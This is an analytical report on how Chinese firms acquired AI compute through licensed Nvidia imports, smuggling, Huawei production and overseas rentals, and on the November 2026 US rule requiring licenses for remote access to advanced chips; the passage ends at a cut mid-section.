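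Domestic chip production depends partly on smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Epoch AI's model, smuggled HBM adds about 230,000 chips to Huawei's 2026 output, either by going directly into chips or by sparing stockpiled HBM. Stopping this trade would reduce the number of chips that official statistics count as Chinese. It would also make the remaining Chinese HBM more valuable, so smaller designers might lose their share of it to Huawei.

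At late-2026 prices, smuggling memory was a cheaper way to get compute than smuggling finished chips. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for a 950DT cost $20,000, allowing for failed packages. With the other parts, the chip cost about $22,500 to $24,250 to make, or $45,000 to $48,500 per H100e. A smuggled B300 cost at least $80,000 per H100e. Smuggling memory works only while Huawei has logic dies waiting for it, and the prices for the memory and the B300 come from very few sources. But if those prices are typical, smugglers and their customers have a strong incentive to switch from servers to memory, which is also much smaller and easier to hide.

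Rented chips make domestic ones more useful in a different way, because a company that trains its models abroad can keep its Ascends for serving them. Without the rented chips, it would have to train on some of the scarce Nvidia hardware in China that it uses to serve customers, or try to train on Ascends. The loss would then be larger than the number of rented H100e.

### Why firms and the state choose differently

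Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI companies back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. For a lab this short of compute, a rented cluster that is ready this month can be worth more than a cheaper one next year, because by then its competitors will have released better models.

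The lab also wants large clusters. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. By renting abroad, the lab avoids the difficulty of making thousands of Ascend chips work together.

The company and the state also see costs differently. A company that pays $37,000 for a 950DT loses all of that money, but for the state, most of it goes to another Chinese company that will invest in the next chip. If the company rents from Oracle, the money leaves the country and buys compute that the US government can cut off. When a company trains on Ascends and reports the faults it finds, every later user of Huawei's software benefits. But the company bears the delay itself, so it will do less of this than the state would like unless officials push it.

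The risks of smuggling vary by buyer. A company with foreign investors, overseas offices or large cloud contracts has a lot to lose from US sanctions, so it may prefer to rent, or to use smuggled servers that belong to a little-known supplier. A university or a company that sells only in China has less to fear.

The state does not always act as one buyer. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that banned B300s had turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom. If the report is right, the company was using smuggled American chips in the same year that the government was urging everyone to buy Chinese ones.

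## How did the mix change as controls tightened and loosened?

The US rules of 2022 and 2023 changed which Nvidia chips Chinese firms bought, but they could still buy them legally. Legal purchases collapsed in April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. They have not recovered, mainly because Beijing has let in few of the chips that Washington later approved. Smuggling and Huawei's output grew so fast that China still gained about twice as much compute in 2025 as in 2024.

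### New compute by year

The table covers Nvidia chips that Chinese firms imported lawfully or smuggled in, and chips that Huawei made. It leaves out rented chips, which no estimate breaks down by year, and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

| Source (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed Nvidia chips | 170,000 (34%) | 60,000 (6%) | 40,000 to 80,000 (4%) |
| Smuggled chips | 160,000 (32%) | 480,000 (44%) | 620,000 (40%) |
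| Huawei | 170,000 (34%) | 550,000 (50%) | 880,000 (56%) |
| Total | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

These figures are rough. The smuggling figures for 2024 and 2025 are Epoch AI's medians. The 2026 figure is less reliable because it is converted from the $11 billion of server trade that Nanos and colleagues found, and some of those servers may have been ordinary. Huawei's first two figures rest on chip counts by Patel and colleagues.

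Licensed imports fell by 110,000 H100e in 2025, while smuggling and Huawei's output together rose by 700,000. The ban deprived Chinese firms of more than 110,000 H100e, because H20 sales had been growing. Nvidia's completed and blocked H20 sales in the quarter of the ban add up to a yearly rate of about 350,000 H100e. Even if smugglers and Huawei had replaced all of that, it would explain less than half of their growth. Most of the shift toward these two routes therefore had other causes, such as rising demand for AI and stronger Nvidia chips.

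### The rules of 2022 and 2023

ChinaTalk's count of lawful imports shows what Chinese firms bought under each set of rules:

| Period | Chips | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100, AMD MI250X | 201,000 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| | Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
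| | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

After the first rule, lawful imports rose from about 2,600 H100e a month to 12,900. The rule didn't cause the increase. Demand for AI chips was low when the A100 came out in 2020, and the H800 does three times as much arithmetic as the A100. The rule forced Chinese firms to accept slower links between chips, a loss that H100e does not measure.

Smuggling seems to have stayed small during that year, which makes sense because a firm that could lawfully buy an H800 had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. The Center for a New American Security judged in late 2023 that the volume was still relatively low, but expected larger operations to follow.

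The second rule had a much clearer effect on arithmetic. Chinese firms bought more than six times as many chips as in the year before, but each chip did only a quarter as much arithmetic on average. Lawful imports stayed at around 13,600 H100e a month while AI companies elsewhere were rapidly buying more. The rule limited the serving of models far less, because the H20 has high memory bandwidth.

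Smuggling then grew to about 159,000 H100e in 2024, by Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90 percent range of 64,000 to 419,000. The timing suggests that the second rule encouraged it. But the estimates start in 2024 partly because researchers assumed that little smuggling had happened before, so the size of the increase is unknown. The estimates also don't measure how quickly smuggling grew during 2024. Epoch AI assigns 18 percent of the year's total to the first quarter and 33 percent to the last only because Nvidia was making more H100s by then.

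Huawei's newer Ascends also went into volume production in early 2024, a few months after the second rule. That was too soon for the rule to have been the cause, since a new chip takes years to design.

### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

The Financial Times found that sellers in China sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months or so after H20 sales stopped in April 2025. That is about 24,000 chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

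Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 40,000 H100e in an average quarter of 2024 and 120,000 in an average quarter of 2025. These estimates include an allowance for undetected smuggling. The Financial Times counted only the sales its reporters could find, but its total for the ban period was still slightly larger than Epoch's quarterly average for 2024. This is fairly good evidence that smuggling had grown.

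It is weaker evidence that the ban was the cause. Nvidia's B200 reached smugglers at almost the same time, and prosecutors date the first B200 shipments in the Super Micro case to April 2025. The same number of chips suddenly held far more compute, and Epoch AI's medians for the two years show how much this matters:

- Chips: 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of 66 percent
- H100e per chip: 0.94 in 2024 and 1.71 in 2025, an increase of 82 percent
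- Total: 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, about three times as much

If smugglers had carried the 2024 mix of chips, the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would have provided only about 263,000 H100e. Roughly two-thirds of the growth in smuggled compute therefore came from better chips.

Better reporting also raises the 2025 figure. The Super Micro indictment pushed up ChinaTalk's median for that year, but the 2024 estimate ChinaTalk built on predated the indictment. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be smuggling that went unnoticed in 2024.

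The estimates also aren't independent evidence that the ban increased smuggling, because part of that increase is built into both. Epoch AI's model allows for much larger sellers during the months of the ban, and ChinaTalk likewise adjusted its simulation.

Epoch AI notes that demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall after Washington lifted the ban in July, which is the best evidence that the ban had an effect. It probably pushed some buyers toward smugglers, but it likely accounted for only a modest share of the tripling in 2025.

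Smuggled chips also replaced the H20s' arithmetic capacity better than their memory bandwidth. Chinese firms had been buying about 300,000 H20s a quarter, or 45,000 H100e, so the smuggled sales that the Financial Times found nearly matched the lost arithmetic capacity. But an H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes of data per second and a B200 about 8,000. Even if all 24,000 smuggled chips had been B200s, they would have replaced only 16 percent of the lost bandwidth. Companies that served models on H20s would have needed many more smuggled chips to replace them.

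Huawei could not have filled the gap quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, versus about three months for similar work at TSMC. A wafer started on the day of the ban would have become a chip in December. Huawei's growth in 2025 came almost entirely from wafers, dies and memory already on order or in storage.

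### The H20 returns, but only on paper

In July 2025 Nvidia applied to resume H20 sales and said US officials had promised to approve them promptly, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair NVIDIA's H20 Is a Powerful Chip*. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* still lists the April restriction on H20 sales among the agency's achievements for the year.

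H20 sales did not recover, because China restricted imports of the chip soon afterward. Epoch AI could not tell whether buyers then went back to the gray market. This was the first time the US loosened a chip control and China chose not to take advantage of it.

### The H200 opening

The H200 was a more serious test because it does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published the licensing rule in January.

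The rule required laboratory tests in the United States and also required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The US government also wanted up to 25 percent of the revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. This took the form of a 25 percent tariff on chips entering the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

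By spring, Nvidia had orders for the H200 but had not delivered any. Tom's Hardware attributes this to contradictory demands from Washington, which required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, and Beijing, which told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

Washington kept approving sales anyway, and by May it had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. More buyers received licenses in July, but actual deliveries were negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

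Beijing relaxed its restrictions slightly that summer. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should use Chinese chips to serve them. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's US license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so storing chips there probably satisfied both governments, but it left the chips idle.

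Figures published in November show where the chips stopped:

| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS for permission to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Most that Beijing was expected to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In mainland China | About 40,000 |

The first two numbers come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and include both AMD's and Nvidia's chips. The next two come from unnamed sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and the last is Grunewald's estimate. If all these numbers are roughly right, BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to sell, and fewer than one in twenty of the approved chips had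 reached the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that 40,000 could be too low. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, though some may still be in Hong Kong. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with a stock of 600,000 chips, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the two people who gave the number were wrong.

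In November, Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia's Colette Kress did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

### Why a forecast for 2026 failed

In early 2026, Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year, excluding rented chips. He expected about 60 percent to come from licensed H200s, 25 percent from Huawei, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. His unit was the B300, which equals 2.3 H100e by 8-bit speed or 3.4 by TPP, so the table gives a range in H100e for each part of the forecast.

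| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Later estimates (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 440,000 to 650,000 | 40,000 to 80,000 |
| Huawei | 180,000 to 270,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggling and proxy fabrication | 110,000 to 160,000 | Up to 620,000 |
| Total | 740,000 to 1.1 million | Up to 1.6 million |

The forecast was about right on US policy. BIS approved more chips than Grunewald expected China to import. But Grunewald wrongly expected Beijing to let the chips in, which must have seemed reasonable when Chinese companies were so short of compute.

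Grunewald also underestimated Huawei. He correctly expected a memory shortage, but Huawei got around much of it by using slower memory and its stockpile. Smuggling was probably higher than he expected too, although 620,000 is an upper estimate. Grunewald called his figures quite rough, and his forecast of the total was closer than his forecast of the mix.

Beijing seems to have been responsible for much of the delay, although the US conditions caused some of it and the tariff made the chips more expensive. The chips in Hong Kong already had US approval, and Chinese companies were clearly willing to pay. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. This works out to about $112,000 per chip, including the server.

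Chinese companies also rushed to order a weaker chip that needs no license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for professional desktop computers, at about $11,400 each (Reuters, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million cards. Nvidia reportedly expected to make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027, and one source said customers in China might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Nvidia's production can therefore limit sales even when neither government blocks them.

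Washington can stop lawful sales on its own, but loosening a control leads to sales only if Beijing allows them. When Washington loosened its controls, Beijing rationed imports. It allowed some H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and reserved the inference market for Chinese suppliers.

Washington's reversals on the H20 probably made Beijing more cautious, since they gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt that H200 licenses would last. A control can thus keep reducing imports after the government that imposed it relaxes it. But Beijing might have protected Huawei's market anyway. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so the import figures cannot distinguish between them.

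### Enforcement without new rules

How strictly BIS applies its rules can matter as much as what they require. Under President Biden, it granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, it granted 16, a drop from about 130 a quarter to about 5. This affected the supply of parts and machines for Chinese factories.

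BIS also stopped enforcing the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips after announcing in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later it had still not removed the rule from the regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small staff to catch smugglers. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads per enforcement agent. BIS requested $303 million for the whole agency for fiscal 2026, $112 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). It received $235 million and has now requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

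The enforcement unit gets about half of the money. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that its resources were "spread too thin" and asked for a large increase:

| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick told another committee that new agents would bring in enough in fines to cover their cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

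In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, nearly all after delivery. Officials stationed abroad did 88 percent of them. If there were 25 such officials that year too, they averaged about 65 checks each. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so only a few of them can have been visits to data centers.

Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162, which BIS presents as a restoration of deterrence. But the totals are a poor measure of enforcement on AI chips. A case against Cadence over chip design software accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. The largest penalty of 2026, $252 million against Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking machines. BIS's count of criminal convictions for the year includes cases about guns and drones sent to Mexico. So far the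 big fines have gone to companies that supply Chinese factories, and the smuggling cases have mostly led to arrests and charges.

### Did the prosecutions reduce smuggling?

After Super Micro's co-founder was charged in March 2026, more cases followed in Taiwan and California, and gray-market prices rose sharply. By the end of October, a server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, over five times the factory price of a B300 server.

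Rising demand seems to explain more of the price increase than enforcement does. Either could raise prices, but if prosecutions had scared off suppliers, the number of smuggled chips should also have fallen. The trade estimate for 2026 suggests instead that smugglers brought in at least as much compute as in 2025. Rental prices also rose in 2026 in countries where companies can buy Nvidia's chips freely.

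That conclusion could easily be wrong, since the estimates for 2025 and 2026 use different methods. Epoch AI thought in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling. Enforcement may also have kept smuggling from growing even faster. A 2026 estimate made with the same method as the 2025 one would help settle this, but nobody has published one.

There is also little evidence that smugglers moved from one country to the next as the authorities caught up. The alleged schemes in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia overlapped in time, and the order in which they became public mostly reflects when investigators and reporters finished their work.

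Some signs point to a shift in who handles the chips. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If some of those chips came from the stock in Hong Kong, the intermediaries were getting around Beijing's import restrictions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that Nvidia asked BIS for permission to sell through companies that may be fronts for smugglers. If so, loosening the rules for licensed sales may have given smugglers another source of chips.

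## What happens when renting abroad needs a license?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license for advanced AI chips that they know will serve Chinese companies on a large scale from a data center abroad. The threshold is about 760 H100s, and the big rental deals described earlier all far exceed it. Chinese labs have few ways to replace that compute within a year. The largest substitute is the stock of Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, which the labs can use only if Beijing allows it.

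### How the rule works

In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule leaves much of that position in place and regulates the chips the data center needs rather than the rental.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the supplier has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, so ByteDance cannot avoid it by renting through Spring, its Singapore company. In US export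 law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. BIS promises to review applications case by case, which gives applicants little indication of their chances.

The control also applies after the first sale. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba, it needs a license at that point. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here. A server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia's chips is therefore covered.

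Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". On its face, this threatens the operator's future chip deliveries but does not order it to switch off the chips it already has. The threat should work on Oracle, which constantly needs new Nvidia chips, but a small operator with one Chinese tenant and no plans to expand has less to lose.

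The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The exemption could matter a lot for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and seems to be the largest renter. The same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and a data center's owner may struggle to tell which a customer is doing.

### How low the threshold is

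A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, or about 39,600 TPP. The number of chips that reaches 12 million TPP is therefore:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 39,600 ≈ 300 chips, or about four 72-chip racks
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 chips, or about three racks

At the factory price of $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, a customer reaches the threshold with about $15 million of hardware. The next table compares the threshold with some of the rental deals described earlier and with the 8,000 or more Blackwell chips that Moonshot wanted to rent in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). The table counts Moonshot's chips as B200s and the GB300 as a B300.

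| Deal | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Nscale, Norway | 2,000 B200s | 79 million | 7 |
| Moonshot, Europe (sought) | 8,000 Blackwells | 317 million | 26 |
| Tencent and Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 324 million | 27 |
| Tencent and a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 594 million | 50 |
| Tencent and Oracle | 100,000 chips, if H100s | 1.6 billion | 130 |

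A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 760 H100s would take about four and a half months to complete this training run, while 30,000 would take less than four days. Below the threshold, a lab can therefore adapt existing models, run small experiments and serve customers, but it cannot keep up with competitors that train much larger models.

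Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so operators cannot avoid it simply by dividing a cluster between buildings. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This fits how training works, because sites with no fast connection between them can hardly share a training run. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

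### Five countries and the chip factories

The second part of the rule now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. In the Los Angeles smuggling case, the exporters could ship without a license because the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore. Both countries would now require one.

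Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the exemption depends on monthly reports. It does not cover the first part of the rule, so an American cloud company can build freely in Malaysia but still needs a license to rent a large cluster there to Tencent. Some invented cases show how the two parts fit together:

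| Case | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian company rents 200 B200s to a Chinese lab | No, this is below the threshold |
| It rents the lab 200 B200s at each of two linked sites | Yes, the sites count together |
| It rents 2,000 B200s to a Chinese firm for recommending videos | No, recommender systems are exempt |
| A Malaysian company imports 100 H100s for local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
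| An American company ships 10,000 B200s to its own Malaysian site for American customers | No, but the shipment must be reported |
| It rents those B200s to a Chinese lab | Yes |

The rule also makes proxy fabrication harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. Both front companies and honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia would now find it harder to place an order with TSMC.

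### The first reactions

Chinese companies expected new limits. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports that US officials were considering them in August, before the rule came out. On November 12, three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese firms were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted. They said a major cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity, other companies had contacted data centers, and smaller labs were considering deals in Southeast Asia (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, The Business Times, 2026).

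The rush to reserve overseas chips probably gained them little. Memory that Huawei bought before the 2024 ban kept its value, but a reservation is worth little if the data center cannot get a license. The rule, which BIS issued four days after the Reuters report, covers services that were already running.

Moonshot had been looking for chips at smaller European cloud companies in early November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). In the week of the announcement, it dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Even at $70,000 per H100e over five years, the top of the price range for large customers, that deal would have covered about 2,100 H100e, nearly three times the threshold. Moonshot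 expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 Business Times report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". Chan reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers outside China, but said it was still assessing the consequences. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Such companies have some reason to overstate the damage, because this lowers investors' expectations, but they also have reasons to reassure shareholders.

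The rule still allows sales to customers who get a license, but Nvidia reportedly went further than it required and halted all AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, as Nanos and colleagues relayed. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes the suspension as temporary. Nvidia may just need time to work out which customers are safe to supply.

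### Where the demand could go

Before the rule, Chinese firms were probably renting 670,000 to 1 million H100e abroad. They could try to keep part of this by splitting it into small rentals, but at 760 H100e per site, keeping all of it would take 880 to 1,320 unlinked data centers, each filled to the threshold. The limit also appears to apply to a data center's Chinese customers combined, so Alibaba and Tencent could not each rent 700 H100s at the same site. Small rentals will probably help universities and startups much more than the big labs.

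Some operators will get licenses. BIS has already approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips, including H200s, to China, so it would be odd for it to refuse a Malaysian data center the same chips for the same customers. BIS seems much less likely to approve clusters of B300s, since it does not allow their sale to China at all.

The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips are never exported. A Chinese lab could rent existing American capacity within weeks if a provider agreed, but new sites would take longer because they need land and power. Renting there would put the lab's models and data under American jurisdiction, where the government could most easily cut off access. After the events of November, few American providers will want to sign a large contract with a Chinese lab.

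Licensed imports could replace more compute, and faster, than any other route. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, they provide about as much arithmetic as 600,000 H100s, which is close to the lower estimate of all the compute that Chinese firms rented. Beijing was expected to admit fewer than 200,000 of them. The loss of overseas clusters gives it a good reason to admit more, particularly for training. But Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips, so the stock may not grow. US rules also cap China's purchases of each chip at half of what American customers buy, and those customers are moving to newer chips.

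Smuggling may rise at first and then fall. Chips that Chinese customers no longer rent are already for sale in Southeast Asia, and if a tenth of the rented compute reached the mainland, smugglers would gain 67,000 to 100,000 H100e. After that, they would have fewer servers to divert, because new shipments to the region need licenses or have stopped. Buyers who need large clusters would still have trouble finding them. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites disputed documents that describe 32 B300 servers inside China. At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, about a thirtieth of what Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe.

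Huawei cannot fill the gap within a year, because it lacks the memory to make more chips, and the chips it does make are weakest at training. Labs can move some Nvidia chips in China from serving customers to training, but that leaves less capacity for customers.

The remaining option is to make do with less compute than planned. IFP's forecast from before the rule, which gives a rough idea of how much less, has China's compute growing from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. The table changes only the rented part of that forecast.

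| Rented compute at the end of 2027 | Rented (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Change from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as IFP forecast | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | None |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1 million | 7 million | −20% |
| Falls by half | 0.5 million | 6.5 million | −26% |
| Ends completely | 0 | 6 million | −32% |

Even in the last case, China would have 30 percent more compute than in 2026. The rule would mostly prevent growth that Chinese firms had been counting on. The loss could be larger if the suspension of shipments also reduces smuggling, or smaller if Beijing admits the H200s. Labs that trained abroad would lose their best clusters, while a company that serves small models from Chinese data centers might be barely affected.

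### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that remote access let Chinese companies get around the existing controls. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The logic is strong if the aim is to limit Chinese AI training, because those controls stopped ByteDance from buying a B200 for its own site in Malaysia but let it use thousands of them at a site someone else owned.

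Remote access is also easier to police than smuggling. A cluster of 10,000 chips stays in one place, draws a lot of power and belongs to a company that wants to buy more chips. The owner bills its customers for usage, so it knows how much each one uses. Moonshot's reported withdrawal from Indonesia suggests that the rule changed behavior within days, without an inspection or a prosecution.

The direct cost to Nvidia should be small as long as it can sell everything it makes. A million H100e is only about 4 percent of its estimated output in 2026, and rental prices were rising before the rule came out, so other customers will probably take most of the chips that Chinese firms give up.

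### Objections

The difficulty of verifying who is renting is a better reason to expect some evasion than to expect the rule to fail. The rule expects data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership, but a Chinese lab can rent through a reseller or a newly founded company in a third country. Nscale's filings named Spring and not ByteDance, even though the parties had no legal reason to hide anything at the time. BIS had only 25 enforcement officials abroad in fiscal 2026, and they already had to check every other kind of controlled export. Hiding a few hundred chips behind an intermediary looks easy, but hiding 10,000 is harder because someone has to pay for them over several years and the operator risks its own chip supply.

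The objection that the rule harms American business is stronger over several years than in 2026. Tencent's contract with Oracle alone is worth $7 billion. If the shortage of AI chips ends, losing Chinese customers will hurt Nvidia and the cloud companies more, and those customers may by then have built their systems around Huawei's chips. The rule may also worry customers with no ties to China, since they can no longer be sure Washington will let their supplier expand.

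The rule also creates legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster writes that it makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier data center projects for Chinese customers were lawful. Companies that relied on the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 may now worry about penalties for deals they had thought were legal. BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) but will accept them until January 19, 2027. The agency also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff have to interpret this text and decide on license applications under it, even though they did not write it.

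Partner countries bear much of the burden. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia has attracted billions of dollars in promised investment from American and Chinese technology companies. Local operators, some of which depend heavily on Chinese tenants, now need a license to import chips that their American competitors can import without one. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter export controls, even though Malaysia has admitted that it lacks proper records of who buys its chips.

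Supporters can reply that these countries profited from a gap in the controls and that some of their companies allegedly helped smugglers. But the United States needs these countries' governments to help inspect shipments and data centers, and a government has less reason to spend money enforcing an American rule that shrinks its data center industry. Quick licenses for ordinary customers would reduce the strain, but BIS has a small staff and now has to handle applications from five more countries.

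### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule can affect rentals only through the supply of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself by adding it to the 2018 law that most export controls are based on. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. Wen reported in November that lawmakers wanted to put several export control measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year.

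The Act could close two gaps by letting BIS restrict Chinese companies' use of chips inside the United States and act against a foreign operator that already has all the chips it needs. It would also strengthen the legal basis for the controls, since companies could no longer argue that renting out a chip falls outside the export laws. But BIS would still have to decide which rentals to restrict, and a later administration could decide differently.

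## Do tighter controls speed up domestic chipmaking?

Controls on foreign AI chips have increased demand for Huawei's chips, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory are a large part of why Huawei cannot fill all its orders. So far the extra demand has mostly lengthened queues and raised prices. It also helps pay for new factories and pushes Chinese developers to fix Huawei's software, and both effects could matter much more by 2030.

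### What each side claims

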